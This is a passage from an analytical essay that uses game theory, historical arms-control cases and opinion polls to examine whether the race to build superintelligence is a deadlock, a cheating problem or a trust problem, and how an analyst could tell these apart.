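| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.06 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.08 | −0.43 | Stag Hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −0.53 | −1.04 | Harmony |

The temptation to cheat disappears when K reaches about 1.59. Above 8.86, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

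Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is a mutual race. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both equilibria. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With the same W and σ, their formulas give the following ranges of K.

| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
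|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | None | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | None | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.35 | None | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

Preemption includes the Prisoner's Dilemma but also covers other cases. With a lead of 0.1 and K at 1.5, the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, so it has Stag Hunt preferences. But the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, so the frontrunner races too. Reassuring the frontrunner would not help, because only the laggard is tempted to cheat.

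With a lead of 0.2 and K at 2.5, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a paused frontrunner. The frontrunner still prefers to pause, because pausing is worth 0.48 to it and racing too is worth 0.37.

Roussel and colleagues find that cooperation becomes easier when winning matters less or uncertainty (σ) is greater. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 at parity, the temptation to cheat disappears at a K of 0.76 instead of 1.59, because cutting corners has less effect on who wins. One of the two states always develops ASI in the model, so σ affects only which one does, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can develop ASI at all.

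The 15 per cent figure sets both the risk of racing and the speed gained by it. If racing gave the same speed at a risk of only 5 per cent, the temptation to cheat would last until K reached 6.8. Roussel and colleagues base the figure on surveys of AI researchers, but a forecast of how likely AI is to end badly does not show how much a pause would reduce that danger.

Deadlock cannot occur at any setting of this model. For a state that wins with probability P when both make the same choice, the formulas in the appendix make a mutual pause better than a mutual race by

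0.15 × [P + (1 − P)(1 − W) + K]

No term in the brackets can be negative. Even if losing control did no harm beyond the loss of the prize (K = 0), two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race would each gain 0.075 from a mutual pause. They gain because one of them still builds ASI during this "pause", with the same odds and prize as in the race but without the 15 per cent risk of losing control. The model therefore assumes that both states have an interest in pausing, and covers only whether they can act on it.

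The result changes if delaying ASI makes the prize less valuable. When the states are at parity and K is 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.50 and a mutual race about 0.28. If delay reduced the value of the prize by more than 45 per cent, both states would prefer to race. For a government that discounts future benefits by 10 per cent a year, a delay of about six years would be enough. If the pause were permanent and therefore worth nothing, the states would be in deadlock at any K below 2.83.

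Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that growing concern about AI is creating more. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their plain-language account of the work, leaves open whether the necessary conditions exist today.

### When a pause means that nobody builds it

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, assumes the opposite about a pause, with both sides getting a payoff of 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If only one side builds it, that side wins unless its AI escapes control, which is a disaster for both. If both build it, each has an equal chance of being first.

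Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −0.5 and disaster −9. If the risk of disaster is below about 2.7 per cent, both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, and the game is Deadlock. Between 2.7 and 10 per cent it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above 10 per cent it is a Stag Hunt.

The post's main version has no Deadlock because it makes losing exactly as bad as winning is good. A mutual race is then worth 0 on average before counting the danger, so any risk makes it worse than a pause. The post mentions the Deadlock range in a footnote but treats it as of little interest, since it does not affect when the Prisoner's Dilemma turns into a Stag Hunt. However, the range matters a great deal for deciding whether two sides have anything to agree on.

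A leader may prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause even if losing is as bad as winning is good. For example, a side with an 80 per cent chance of finishing first prefers the race at any risk below about 6 per cent. Its rival prefers the pause at any level of risk.

A smaller winner's advantage also has opposite effects under the two kinds of pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it makes cooperation easier because each side gains less by cheating. If a pause is permanent, however, it can cause a deadlock, because even the loser of a race shares in the benefits of ASI. Two level states would prefer a mutual race to a permanent pause until K reached 2.83 if W were 1, and until K reached 4.25 if W were 0.5.

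### Which of the quantities anyone can measure

The models differ mainly in how they treat the danger of racing, the value of a lead and the cost of delay.

| Model | Danger of racing | Value of being first | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Grows as the winner cuts safety | Depends on enmity | None |
| Abraham and colleagues | Fixed cost if either side accelerates | A − B | None, except for interim returns in the repeated version |
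| Katzke and Futerman | Enough to make both prefer restraint | Decisive military advantage | None |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Lowers the value of a mutual race | Smaller than racers suppose | Acknowledged, but not in the payoffs |
| Roussel and colleagues | 15% if a racing state wins | Anything from nothing to everything | None |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Any probability of disaster | Equal to the cost of losing in the main version | All the benefits of superintelligence |

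A developer can estimate the revenue it would lose by postponing a release, and a government can estimate how much existing AI adds to growth. These figures correspond to the interim returns in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game. The benefits of systems not yet built are much harder to estimate, and they may make up most of the loss from a long pause.

Analysts can measure a commercial lead by how long rivals take to match a new model and how much more customers pay for it in the meantime. They can also test how well a company protects its models from theft, which affects how long a lead lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that observers generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the most capable states. The military value of ASI is the main reason for racing in several of these models of the AI race, but nobody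 can observe it before ASI exists.

Researchers can count accidents and test how often current systems misbehave, but they cannot yet measure the chance of a catastrophe or how much racing adds to it. Even an exact probability would not show which game the parties are in, because that also depends on how much worse they consider a disaster than a rival's victory. In the LessWrong post's model, if a side considers disaster 9 times as bad as winning is good, it stops being tempted to cheat when the risk reaches 10 per cent. If it considers disaster 99 times as bad, it stops at 1 per cent. Testing AI systems cannot reveal this ratio, because it depends on the values of the people making the decision.

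## Inferring interests from conduct

An analyst who cannot measure what a government or developer values can try to infer it from what that party does. Racing is weak evidence, because parties race in a deadlock, a cheating problem and a trust problem alike. It shows only that each party would rather race than hold back alone. The analyst can't tell from it whether either party also prefers a mutual race (DD) to mutual restraint (CC), because parties that are already racing never get to choose between the two.

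### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move an analyst who starts out thinking that deadlock and coordination failure are equally likely:

chance of deadlock = D/(D + F)

D is the probability of seeing the evidence if the parties are in deadlock, and F is the probability if they have a coordination failure. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Evidence | D | F | Chance of deadlock afterwards |
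|---|---|---|---|
| A party races | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| It refuses a verified version of its own proposal | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| It accepts a verified version of its own proposal | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11% |

Racing does not change the odds because a party is certain to race whether or not it wants an agreement. The 0.2 allows for a party that wants an agreement but refuses for another reason, such as distrust of the inspectors. The 0.1 allows for a party that accepts a deal it does not want because it expects the talks to fail later.

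The conclusion also depends on the analyst's initial estimate. After the same refusal, an analyst who first put the chance of deadlock at 20 per cent would raise it to 53 per cent, while one who started at 80 per cent, following Oye's advice to suspect Deadlock first, would raise it to 95 per cent.

Racing would be mild evidence of deadlock if some parties with a mutual interest managed to hold back. Suppose parties always race in a deadlock but only 70 per cent of the time in a coordination failure. A year of racing then raises the chance of deadlock from 50 to 59 per cent. Further years of racing may add little, because whatever kept the parties from agreeing in the first year will usually still be there in the second. The chance would reach 86 per cent after five years only if each year were independent evidence.

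### A race with known payoffs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han set the payoffs themselves, so they could check interests inferred from conduct against the true ones. Nobody can do this outside a laboratory.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. A Safe move took the company one step forward and an Unsafe move one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and two players who tied shared it. But a player who won or tied could lose all earnings from the race. The probability of that was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk *p* of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

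Mutual safety becomes better for both players when the maximum risk reaches about 13 per cent. One of these maximum risks is below that threshold, and two are above it. The table shows one player's average earnings if both must choose one kind of move for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe (CC) | Both Unsafe (DD) | Only this player Unsafe (DC) | Only the other Unsafe (CD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
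| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the players are in Deadlock. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs are ordered as in a Stag Hunt, but only because the table leaves out a subtler way to cheat. A player who makes one Unsafe move and then plays Safe finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays Safe, and runs almost no risk. In a nine-round race, this earns about 103 at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 99 at 90 per cent, compared with 59 from mutual safety. With that option included, both versions become dilemmas in which the players share an interest in safety but each can gain by cheating.

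The analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels. They also expected participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. In a version they added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

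These frequencies give rough values for D and F. Suppose an observer does not know whether the maximum risk was 10 or 60 per cent and sees one participant make one Unsafe move. The observer should raise their estimate of the chance of deadlock only from 50 to 53 per cent, because people who would all have gained from mutual safety played Unsafe nearly as often as people who would not. It would take about eleven Unsafe moves in a row, by eleven different people, to change the estimate as much as the single refusal in the first table does.

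Even the difference of eight percentage points may not come from the payoffs. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the participants in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version, and the two versions ran months apart. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the maximum risk had no statistically significant effect on play after the first round.

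Participants' responses to their opponents look more promising for inferring interests, because a player in Deadlock has little reason to reward restraint. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had just played Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model accounted for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe, and its estimate was about 1.3, which chance might explain. Part of the apparent response may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to play Unsafe anyway.

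The estimates also pool all three levels of risk, so they do not show whether people in Deadlock responded less than the others. They might have responded just as much, because the prize went to whoever was ahead, and even a player who cared nothing for mutual safety had reason to speed up when the opponent did. Position in the race had a mixed effect. If both players had just played Safe, the one in front was less likely to turn Unsafe, but for players who had just played Unsafe, the estimate points the other way. A developer that speeds up whenever its rival does may want mutual restraint, or it may only want to avoid losing.

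### What happened when Moscow accepted Western terms

A party that proposes a rule may want the rule, or may want credit for proposing something it expects its rival to reject. Only the rival's acceptance tests which of these it wants. The 1955 disarmament talks, which Evangelista diagnosed as a Deadlock, came close to being such a test.

In June 1954 Britain and France proposed to cut conventional forces and ban nuclear weapons in stages. The Soviet Union agreed that September to negotiate on this basis, returned to its old demands in February 1955, and dropped them again in March. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) recounts how it then accepted several Western terms at once on 10 May. Instead of insisting that all five great powers cut their forces by a third, it accepted the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United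 States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also accepted a single inspection body instead of two, and a later date for the nuclear ban.

Two days later the American delegate, James Wadsworth, said he was gratified that Moscow had largely accepted Western ideas. On 18 May the Western delegations adjourned the talks over Soviet protests, apparently because a summit in Geneva that July might change the terms of discussion. At the summit the Western leaders did not mention the positions they had defended in the spring. On 6 September Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant on disarmament, placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position the United States had taken before the summit.

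Secret American papers suggest that the reluctance predated the Soviet offer. In a June 1954 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) called it most unrealistic to expect any disarmament agreement with Moscow that would not seriously harm American security, and advised against further negotiation until Soviet conduct changed. The minutes of the National Security Council (1955) for 26 May 1955, sixteen days after the Soviet offer, show Stassen recommending that the United States stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower broadly agreed that there was little chance of removing the danger through a ban. He also worried that the Russians might learn what Washington was considering and use it to press for more concessions.

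An analyst would expect this pattern from a government that had proposed terms it did not want, but Moscow had not accepted all of the West's terms. The West wanted inspectors to go wherever they judged necessary, while Moscow would let them see only a specified list of sites. The West also wanted each stage of disarmament to begin after the inspectors were in place and had reported on the previous stage, while Moscow wanted a fixed timetable. Moscow admitted in its proposal that a state could hide nuclear weapons from any inspectors. Hansard (1955) records that the British minister Anthony Nutting welcomed the Soviet change in Parliament on 13 June but called the inspection body "the nub of the whole question". It also records that in November the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, said the West had always made its proposals conditional on effective control, which Moscow had still not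 accepted.

The United States also had not endorsed all of the terms that the Soviet Union accepted. The date for the nuclear ban came from a compromise that Britain and France had offered in April, under which the ban would begin after three-quarters of the conventional cuts. Clemens and Griffiths note that the United States and Canada had withheld their approval until they heard Moscow's answer. American reluctance on this point was therefore not a retreat from an American promise. Stassen's review of policy had also begun before the Soviet move, since Eisenhower had decided to appoint him after a meeting in February.

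The Soviet position also changed. At Geneva, Moscow dropped some awkward demands, such as the closure of all foreign bases within two years, but it added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 troops for smaller powers. NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000 at the time. The following year, a Western delegate told the United Nations disarmament commission that Moscow had itself retreated by dropping the link between nuclear and conventional disarmament that it had accepted in May 1955 (United Nations, 1956). If so, Moscow may have accepted the link partly as a tactic, and Washington may have suspected this.

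All this makes the American withdrawal weaker evidence of deadlock than the refusal of a fully verified proposal would have been. If a government that wanted an agreement would have withdrawn half the time because of the gaps in inspection, F rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the chance of deadlock falls from 82 to 64 per cent. The rest of the argument depends on the secret papers, which also need careful reading. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected mainly that Moscow would cheat, but a government that wanted an agreement and distrusted its rival would say the same. However, the evidence of good faith they wanted first included freedom for the countries of eastern Europe, the withdrawal of Soviet forces to their own borders and the removal of the Iron Curtain. A government that will trust its rival only after such changes is, for practical purposes, unwilling to agree.

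The papers also narrow the range of agreements that the United States can be said to have opposed. Stassen's plan kept American nuclear weapons but proposed a bilateral agreement to level off the means of delivering them and open both countries to inspection against surprise attack. He told the National Security Council that the plan stressed the advantages to both sides. The evidence therefore supports Evangelista's diagnosis well for comprehensive disarmament with a nuclear ban, but less well for other agreements the two governments might have made that year.

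A similar test on AI standards would have the same weaknesses. A developer that proposed a shared testing rule and then backed out when a rival accepted it would look like a party in deadlock. Before concluding this, an analyst would have to check that the rival had accepted the whole rule, including the inspections, and that the developer's own leadership had approved the proposal. The developer might also be holding out for better terms, as Fearon argued about many failed talks.

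### When checking gets cheaper

Better verification can solve a cheating problem but cannot make an unwilling party want restraint, so whether an agreement follows new verification technology is evidence about the parties' interests. An agreement is stronger evidence of a mutual interest than the lack of one is of deadlock. Suppose that within five years of such an invention, parties with a mutual interest reach an agreement 40 per cent of the time, and parties in deadlock do so 5 per cent of the time, because something else changes their minds. If the chance of deadlock was 50 per cent beforehand, an agreement would lower it to 11 per cent, but the lack of one would raise it only to 61 per cent.

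The lack of an agreement is weak evidence of the parties' interests, because faster detection may solve one problem and leave another. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, shortening the detection lag turns a cheating problem into a trust problem, and two firms that expect each other to race still do. New technology can also make inspections cheaper without making them less revealing. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states often fail to agree more because of what inspectors would learn than because of what inspections cost.

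The parties may also disagree about how much checking is enough. In 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on nuclear tests under an international commission, but Clemens and Griffiths write that during 1955 and 1956 it came to deny that such a ban needed any special inspection machinery. A new verification tool does not help if one side thinks the existing ones are enough and the other keeps raising its requirements. A side that does not want the agreement has a motive to keep raising its requirements.

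Even before there is a treaty, a government's attitude to verification technology can offer a clue to whether it wants an agreement. A government that wants a limit on training has reason to help pay for the monitoring technology that would make the limit enforceable. One that does not want the limit may prefer verification to remain impossible, since this gives it a respectable reason to refuse. But governments also pay for chip monitoring for other purposes, such as enforcing their own export rules, and they may resist inspection of something they would be willing to limit. Evangelista noted in 1990 that the US Navy had resisted intrusive methods of telling nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones. A navy might do so because it wants to keep the nuclear missiles or because it does not want foreigners aboard its ships.

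### Restraint abroad and politics at home

Another test looks at whether a party's policy changes when its rival holds back. Parties with different preferences should respond differently.

| Preferences | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Refuse | Refuse |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, played once | Refuse | Refuse |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated, with a reciprocal strategy | Restrain | Refuse |
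| Stag Hunt | Restrain | Refuse |
| Chicken | Refuse | Restrain |
| Harmony | Restrain | Restrain |

Political scientists have argued over a test of this kind in climate policy. Many scholars explain weak climate policies by free-riding, in which each country leaves emissions cuts to others. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argued that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would watch each other closely and make their own cuts depend on what others did. They found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not a treaty against free-riding was in place. They thought that conflict within countries between those who gain and those who lose from climate policy explained the record at least as well. Kennard and Schnakenberg replied in a 2023 comment that the evidence did not refute the free-riding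 theory.

The second row of the table supports the reply. Suppose each of two countries pays 3 to cut its emissions, and each country's cut benefits both by 2. If both cut, each ends with 4 − 3 = 1. If neither cuts, each ends with 0. If only one cuts, it ends with −1 and the other ends with 2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so neither government cuts if they face it only once. Now suppose an election in one country brings in a coalition whose supporters build wind turbines, and the new government counts their profits as a further gain of 2 from cutting. It ends with 3 if both cut and 1 if it cuts alone, so it cuts whatever the other country does. An observer would see a policy that follows domestic politics and ignores the other country throughout. Yet before the election, both countries would have gained from an agreement, which they failed to reach because of free-riding.

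A policy that ignores the rival is therefore compatible with deadlock, a cheating problem and Harmony. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know whether the government would do more under an agreement that also bound the other side, and policies adopted without such an agreement cannot show this. Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence is still relevant to the remedy, because if elections and lobbies change a government's policy and foreign restraint does not, reassurance from abroad is unlikely to change it either. Evangelista drew a similar lesson from 1955. He criticised Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of copying a rival's last move, because it treats a state as a single actor and ignores domestic pressure to build arms.

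A policy that changes along with a rival's may also not be a response to it. Two developers may postpone releases in the same month because the same supplier delivered chips late, or because outsiders found an attack that worked on both companies' models. The second delay is a response only if the first one caused it, and the second developer must have noticed the first delay and believed it was real. States have reasons to manipulate the signals they send, as Bowen points out in a dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances. A government that ignores a rival's announced pause may be in deadlock, or it may think the announcement is false.

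Even the direction of a state's response to a rival can be hard to interpret. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, considered a state that builds defences, so that its rival needs 10 per cent more weapons for the same military effect. Each unit of effect then costs the rival 10 per cent more. If the rival buys 5 per cent fewer units of effect, it ends up with between 4 and 5 per cent more weapons. If it buys 15 per cent fewer, it ends up with between 6 and 7 per cent fewer weapons. The first response looks aggressive and the second looks restrained, but the only difference is how sensitive the rival is to price.

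### Estimating the payoffs

A more ambitious approach is to estimate what each party values from its record and then work out which game it is in. Lichbach examined the mathematics behind this approach, using models that go back to Lewis Fry Richardson, in which each state's arms depend on its rival's. He found that the form of the model can determine which game the analyst finds before anyone looks at the data. Of the two specific versions he tried, one was compatible with the outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock but not with those of Chicken, and neither could produce the outcome of a Stag Hunt.

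A simpler model than Lichbach's shows how this can happen. Suppose having arms adds 2 to a state's payoff whatever its rival does, and the rival's arms subtract 3. The state gets 0 if neither arms, 2 if it alone arms, −1 if both do and −3 if only the rival does, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the rival's arms subtract only 1, the state gets 1 when both arm, and the game is Deadlock. No choice of numbers makes this model a Stag Hunt, because in a Stag Hunt arms are worth having only if the rival has them too, while the model gives them the same value whether or not the rival arms. An analyst who fitted the model to two states arming out of fear in a Stag Hunt would conclude that they wanted arms for their own sake.

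An analyst can fix this by letting the value of a party's arms depend on what its rival has. But estimating that dependence requires observations from times when the rival held back, and if both parties have always raced, there are none. The analyst could instead ask the parties what they would do if the rival held back, or assume an answer. In a model of AI competition, assuming that a faster release always earns a developer the same extra amount, whatever its rivals do, rules out a trust problem from the start.

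### What past arms races can add

Downs and colleagues drew on more varied historical cases, nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war, to examine how well unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation could slow such races. They expected this to depend on the states' preferences and on four sources of uncertainty: deliberate deception, poor intelligence, misreading of the other side's actions, and leaders' imperfect control over their own organisations.

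Their analysis starts from each state's separate preferences and then combines them into a game. They left out Chicken because it is too unstable to explain a race that goes on for years. If they are right, a long race makes Chicken less likely but doesn't show whether the game is Deadlock, the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt. But they also found that some of the games they had excluded can lead to arms races when states have imperfect information. Uncertainty about a rival's arsenal may keep a government racing for years, even if it would gladly hold back with better information.

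The way historians choose cases can distort the lessons they draw. Downs and colleagues cite political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of eight arms races that did not result in war, from the French-English rivalry that began in 1840 to the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Suppose there had been twenty races, ten deadlocks and ten coordination failures, and that six of the deadlocks but only two of the coordination failures had led to war. Only a third of the twelve peaceful races would be deadlocks, so someone who studied just those twelve would be too hopeful about what reassurance and inspection can do.

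A treaty that ends an arms race shows that the parties had a mutual interest by the time they signed, but not that they had one from the start. The United States and Japan began a naval race in 1916 and agreed to limit their largest warships in 1922. The First World War had ended in between, and both governments wanted to spend less, so the race may have begun as a deadlock and only later given way to a shared interest in limits. Whether a race counts as ending peacefully also depends on the end date historians choose. Huntington lists the race between England and Germany as ending peacefully in 1912, two years before the two countries went to war.

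## Asking the parties what they prefer

Officials whose countries have only ever raced can still say how they would rank the other outcomes. In the direct method, an interviewer asks decision-makers on each side to rate all four outcomes for their own country, then to guess how the other side would rate them. This separates what each side wants from what it thinks its rival wants.

| Each side's own ratings | What each side thinks the other rates highest | Diagnosis |
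|---|---|---|
| At least one side rates DD above CC | Any outcome | Deadlock |
| Both rate CC above DD, but DC highest | DC | Cheating problem |
| Both rate CC highest and CD lowest | CC, but neither is sure | Trust problem |
| Both rate CC highest and CD lowest | DC | Trust problem caused by a mistaken belief |

A dispute over terms does not show up in these ratings, because CC stands for one particular agreement. The interviewer would have to ask about several agreements to find such a dispute.

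### When each side misjudges the other

Suppose an official on each side gives the following answers on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Outcome for the country concerned | Rating for own country | Guess at the rival's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (CC) | 8 | 3 |
| It races alone (DC) | 5 | 9 |
| Both race (DD) | −4 | −4 |
| It holds back alone (CD) | −10 | −10 |

Under the Stag Hunt formula, each official should hold back if at least 67 per cent sure that the rival will too. But each thinks the rival does better by racing, whether the other side holds back (9 rather than 3) or races (−4 rather than −10). Both therefore race and get −4, although mutual restraint would have given each 8. Each then takes the other's racing as proof that it judged its rival correctly.

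In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1993) called this situation a perceptual dilemma and defined it by three conditions. Both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to any other outcome, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each believes that the other would most like to be the only one arming. The true preferences are those of a Stag Hunt, so a perceptual dilemma is a trust problem caused by each side's mistaken belief about what the other prefers.

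The definition does not specify whether each side thinks the other prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. If the officials above had put the rival's rating of CC at −6 instead of 3, each would have believed that the two countries were in deadlock and seen little point in talks. An analyst who asked them only about the rival would have wrongly reported a deadlock, because both governments wanted mutual restraint most.

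Plous first made this case about the nuclear arms race in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985), using survey data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for Soviet political elites, and a review of both countries' political declarations. The Soviet evidence is weaker, because people standing in for a government may misjudge its preferences, and a government that hoped to exploit its rival's restraint would also declare support for disarmament.

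For the 1993 article, members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated the preferences of American and Soviet leaders. Plous presented their answers as further evidence for a perceptual dilemma, but accepted that the two countries' preferences had resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma during much of the Cold War. By contrast, respondents to a separate Australian survey of federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups more often saw a Prisoner's Dilemma, and many thought both superpowers aggressive. Outsiders have less reason than the parties to misreport the parties' preferences, but they are guessing what those preferences are.

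### Opening with restraint

A government that suspects a perceptual dilemma can test this by showing restraint first. In an experiment, Plous (1987) compared two strategies in both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a perceptual dilemma. The first matched the other player's moves, and the second cooperated unconditionally before switching to matching.

The matching strategy sustained competitive behaviour, attitudes and emotions in both games. Opening with restraint produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who match each other's refusals never find out that both would have preferred to stop. A player who sees unexpected restraint has reason to revise its beliefs, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it also has reason to take advantage of that restraint.

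The experiment did not include a deadlock, so it cannot show how to tell an unwilling rival from one that is merely tempted to cheat.

Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of initiatives, and the time limit caps the loss. By the officials' ratings above, a country is 6 points worse off in each period it holds back alone than in a mutual race, and 12 points better off in each period of mutual restraint. Two periods of lone restraint therefore lose it 12 points. If a willing rival would then join in for four periods, the country would gain 48 points, so the attempt is worthwhile if the rival is at least 25 per cent likely to be willing. For AI, the calculation fails if a rival could gain a permanent lead during those two periods.

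### What Americans say about slowing down

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI, but usually about the speed of development in general. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. El Balad's Arabic-language report *86% of Americans Support Imposing Independent Safety Standards on AI Companies* describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which 30 per cent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, and 47 per cent wanted to slow it for the same purpose. Neither question specified what China would do in the meantime.

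Other pollsters ask whether people would accept restraint if it let China get ahead, which is close to asking about CD. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll five months later in which opinion was split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

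The Change Research result is weak evidence that most voters would hold back even if China did not, although that is its literal meaning. Voters with that preference would be in Harmony or Chicken, and the United States would need no agreement to restrain itself. But respondents may have taken "stricter rules" to mean something much milder than a halt, and "might lose the lead" to mean something much milder than certain defeat. Many Americans also don't believe their country has a lead to lose. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 per cent of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced in AI, and 12 per cent thought the United States was.

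Americans also want their country to lead in AI. Gallup found that 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew's total was similar, with 43 per cent calling American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 per cent somewhat important. In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China but also wanted development to slow down.

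In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 per cent of respondents wanted a pause or a slowdown and 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least 46 per cent must have given both answers. Someone with Stag Hunt preferences, who most wants both countries to stop but fears stopping alone, could answer this way. So could someone with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, who would prefer that China stop while the United States continues.

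None of these results answers Oye's first question. The questions left out a slowdown that China also observes (CC), so the results can't show whether respondents prefer it to a race in which neither country slows (DD).

An older poll, run in June 2024 by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours a more cautious path, came closer. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that it offered voters two ways to use an American lead in AI. Half wanted the United States to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23 per cent wanted it to build as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing. This suggests that many Americans prefer general restraint to dominance, but under the option they chose, Washington would impose that restraint without making concessions to China. The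 institute's 2026 survey found 55 per cent in favour of coordinating standards with allies and 26 per cent against, but this is weak evidence of support for an agreement with a rival.

In that survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Their choices show how much the alternative matters.

| Choice | For the first option | For the second option |
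|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

The three rows together give a consistent order of preference among Americans, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. The first row alone might suggest that they want a ban. The same technique could rank the four outcomes of a race with China.

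### Evidence from China and from experts

Surveys in China leave the same gap. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that about 61 per cent of students surveyed at elite Chinese universities in 2024 said AI would not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while about 26 per cent thought it would develop safely regardless. The majority's view implies that cooperation would be useful, but a student could hold it and still think China should accept the danger rather than give up growth.

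The Chinese public also expects more from AI than Americans do. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. These expectations make deadlock over a strict limit more plausible, but the article warns that it can be hard to tell optimism from fear in a population that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

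Distrust is easier to document than preferences. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that only 17 per cent of Chinese respondents in 2025 viewed the United States as a friend, although most wanted to combine cooperation with containment. Both findings fit a perceptual dilemma, but they fit a Prisoner's Dilemma just as well, because the distrust would be justified if the rival really meant to cheat.

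Surveys of AI researchers measure how dangerous they think the technology is. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. These estimates do not show whether the researchers would accept a pause, still less whether a government would. Collections of expert statements are less useful. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gathers warnings from Chinese officials and specialists, but a selection of promising statements cannot show how many of their colleagues agree.

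### Does rising concern mean more interest in a pause?

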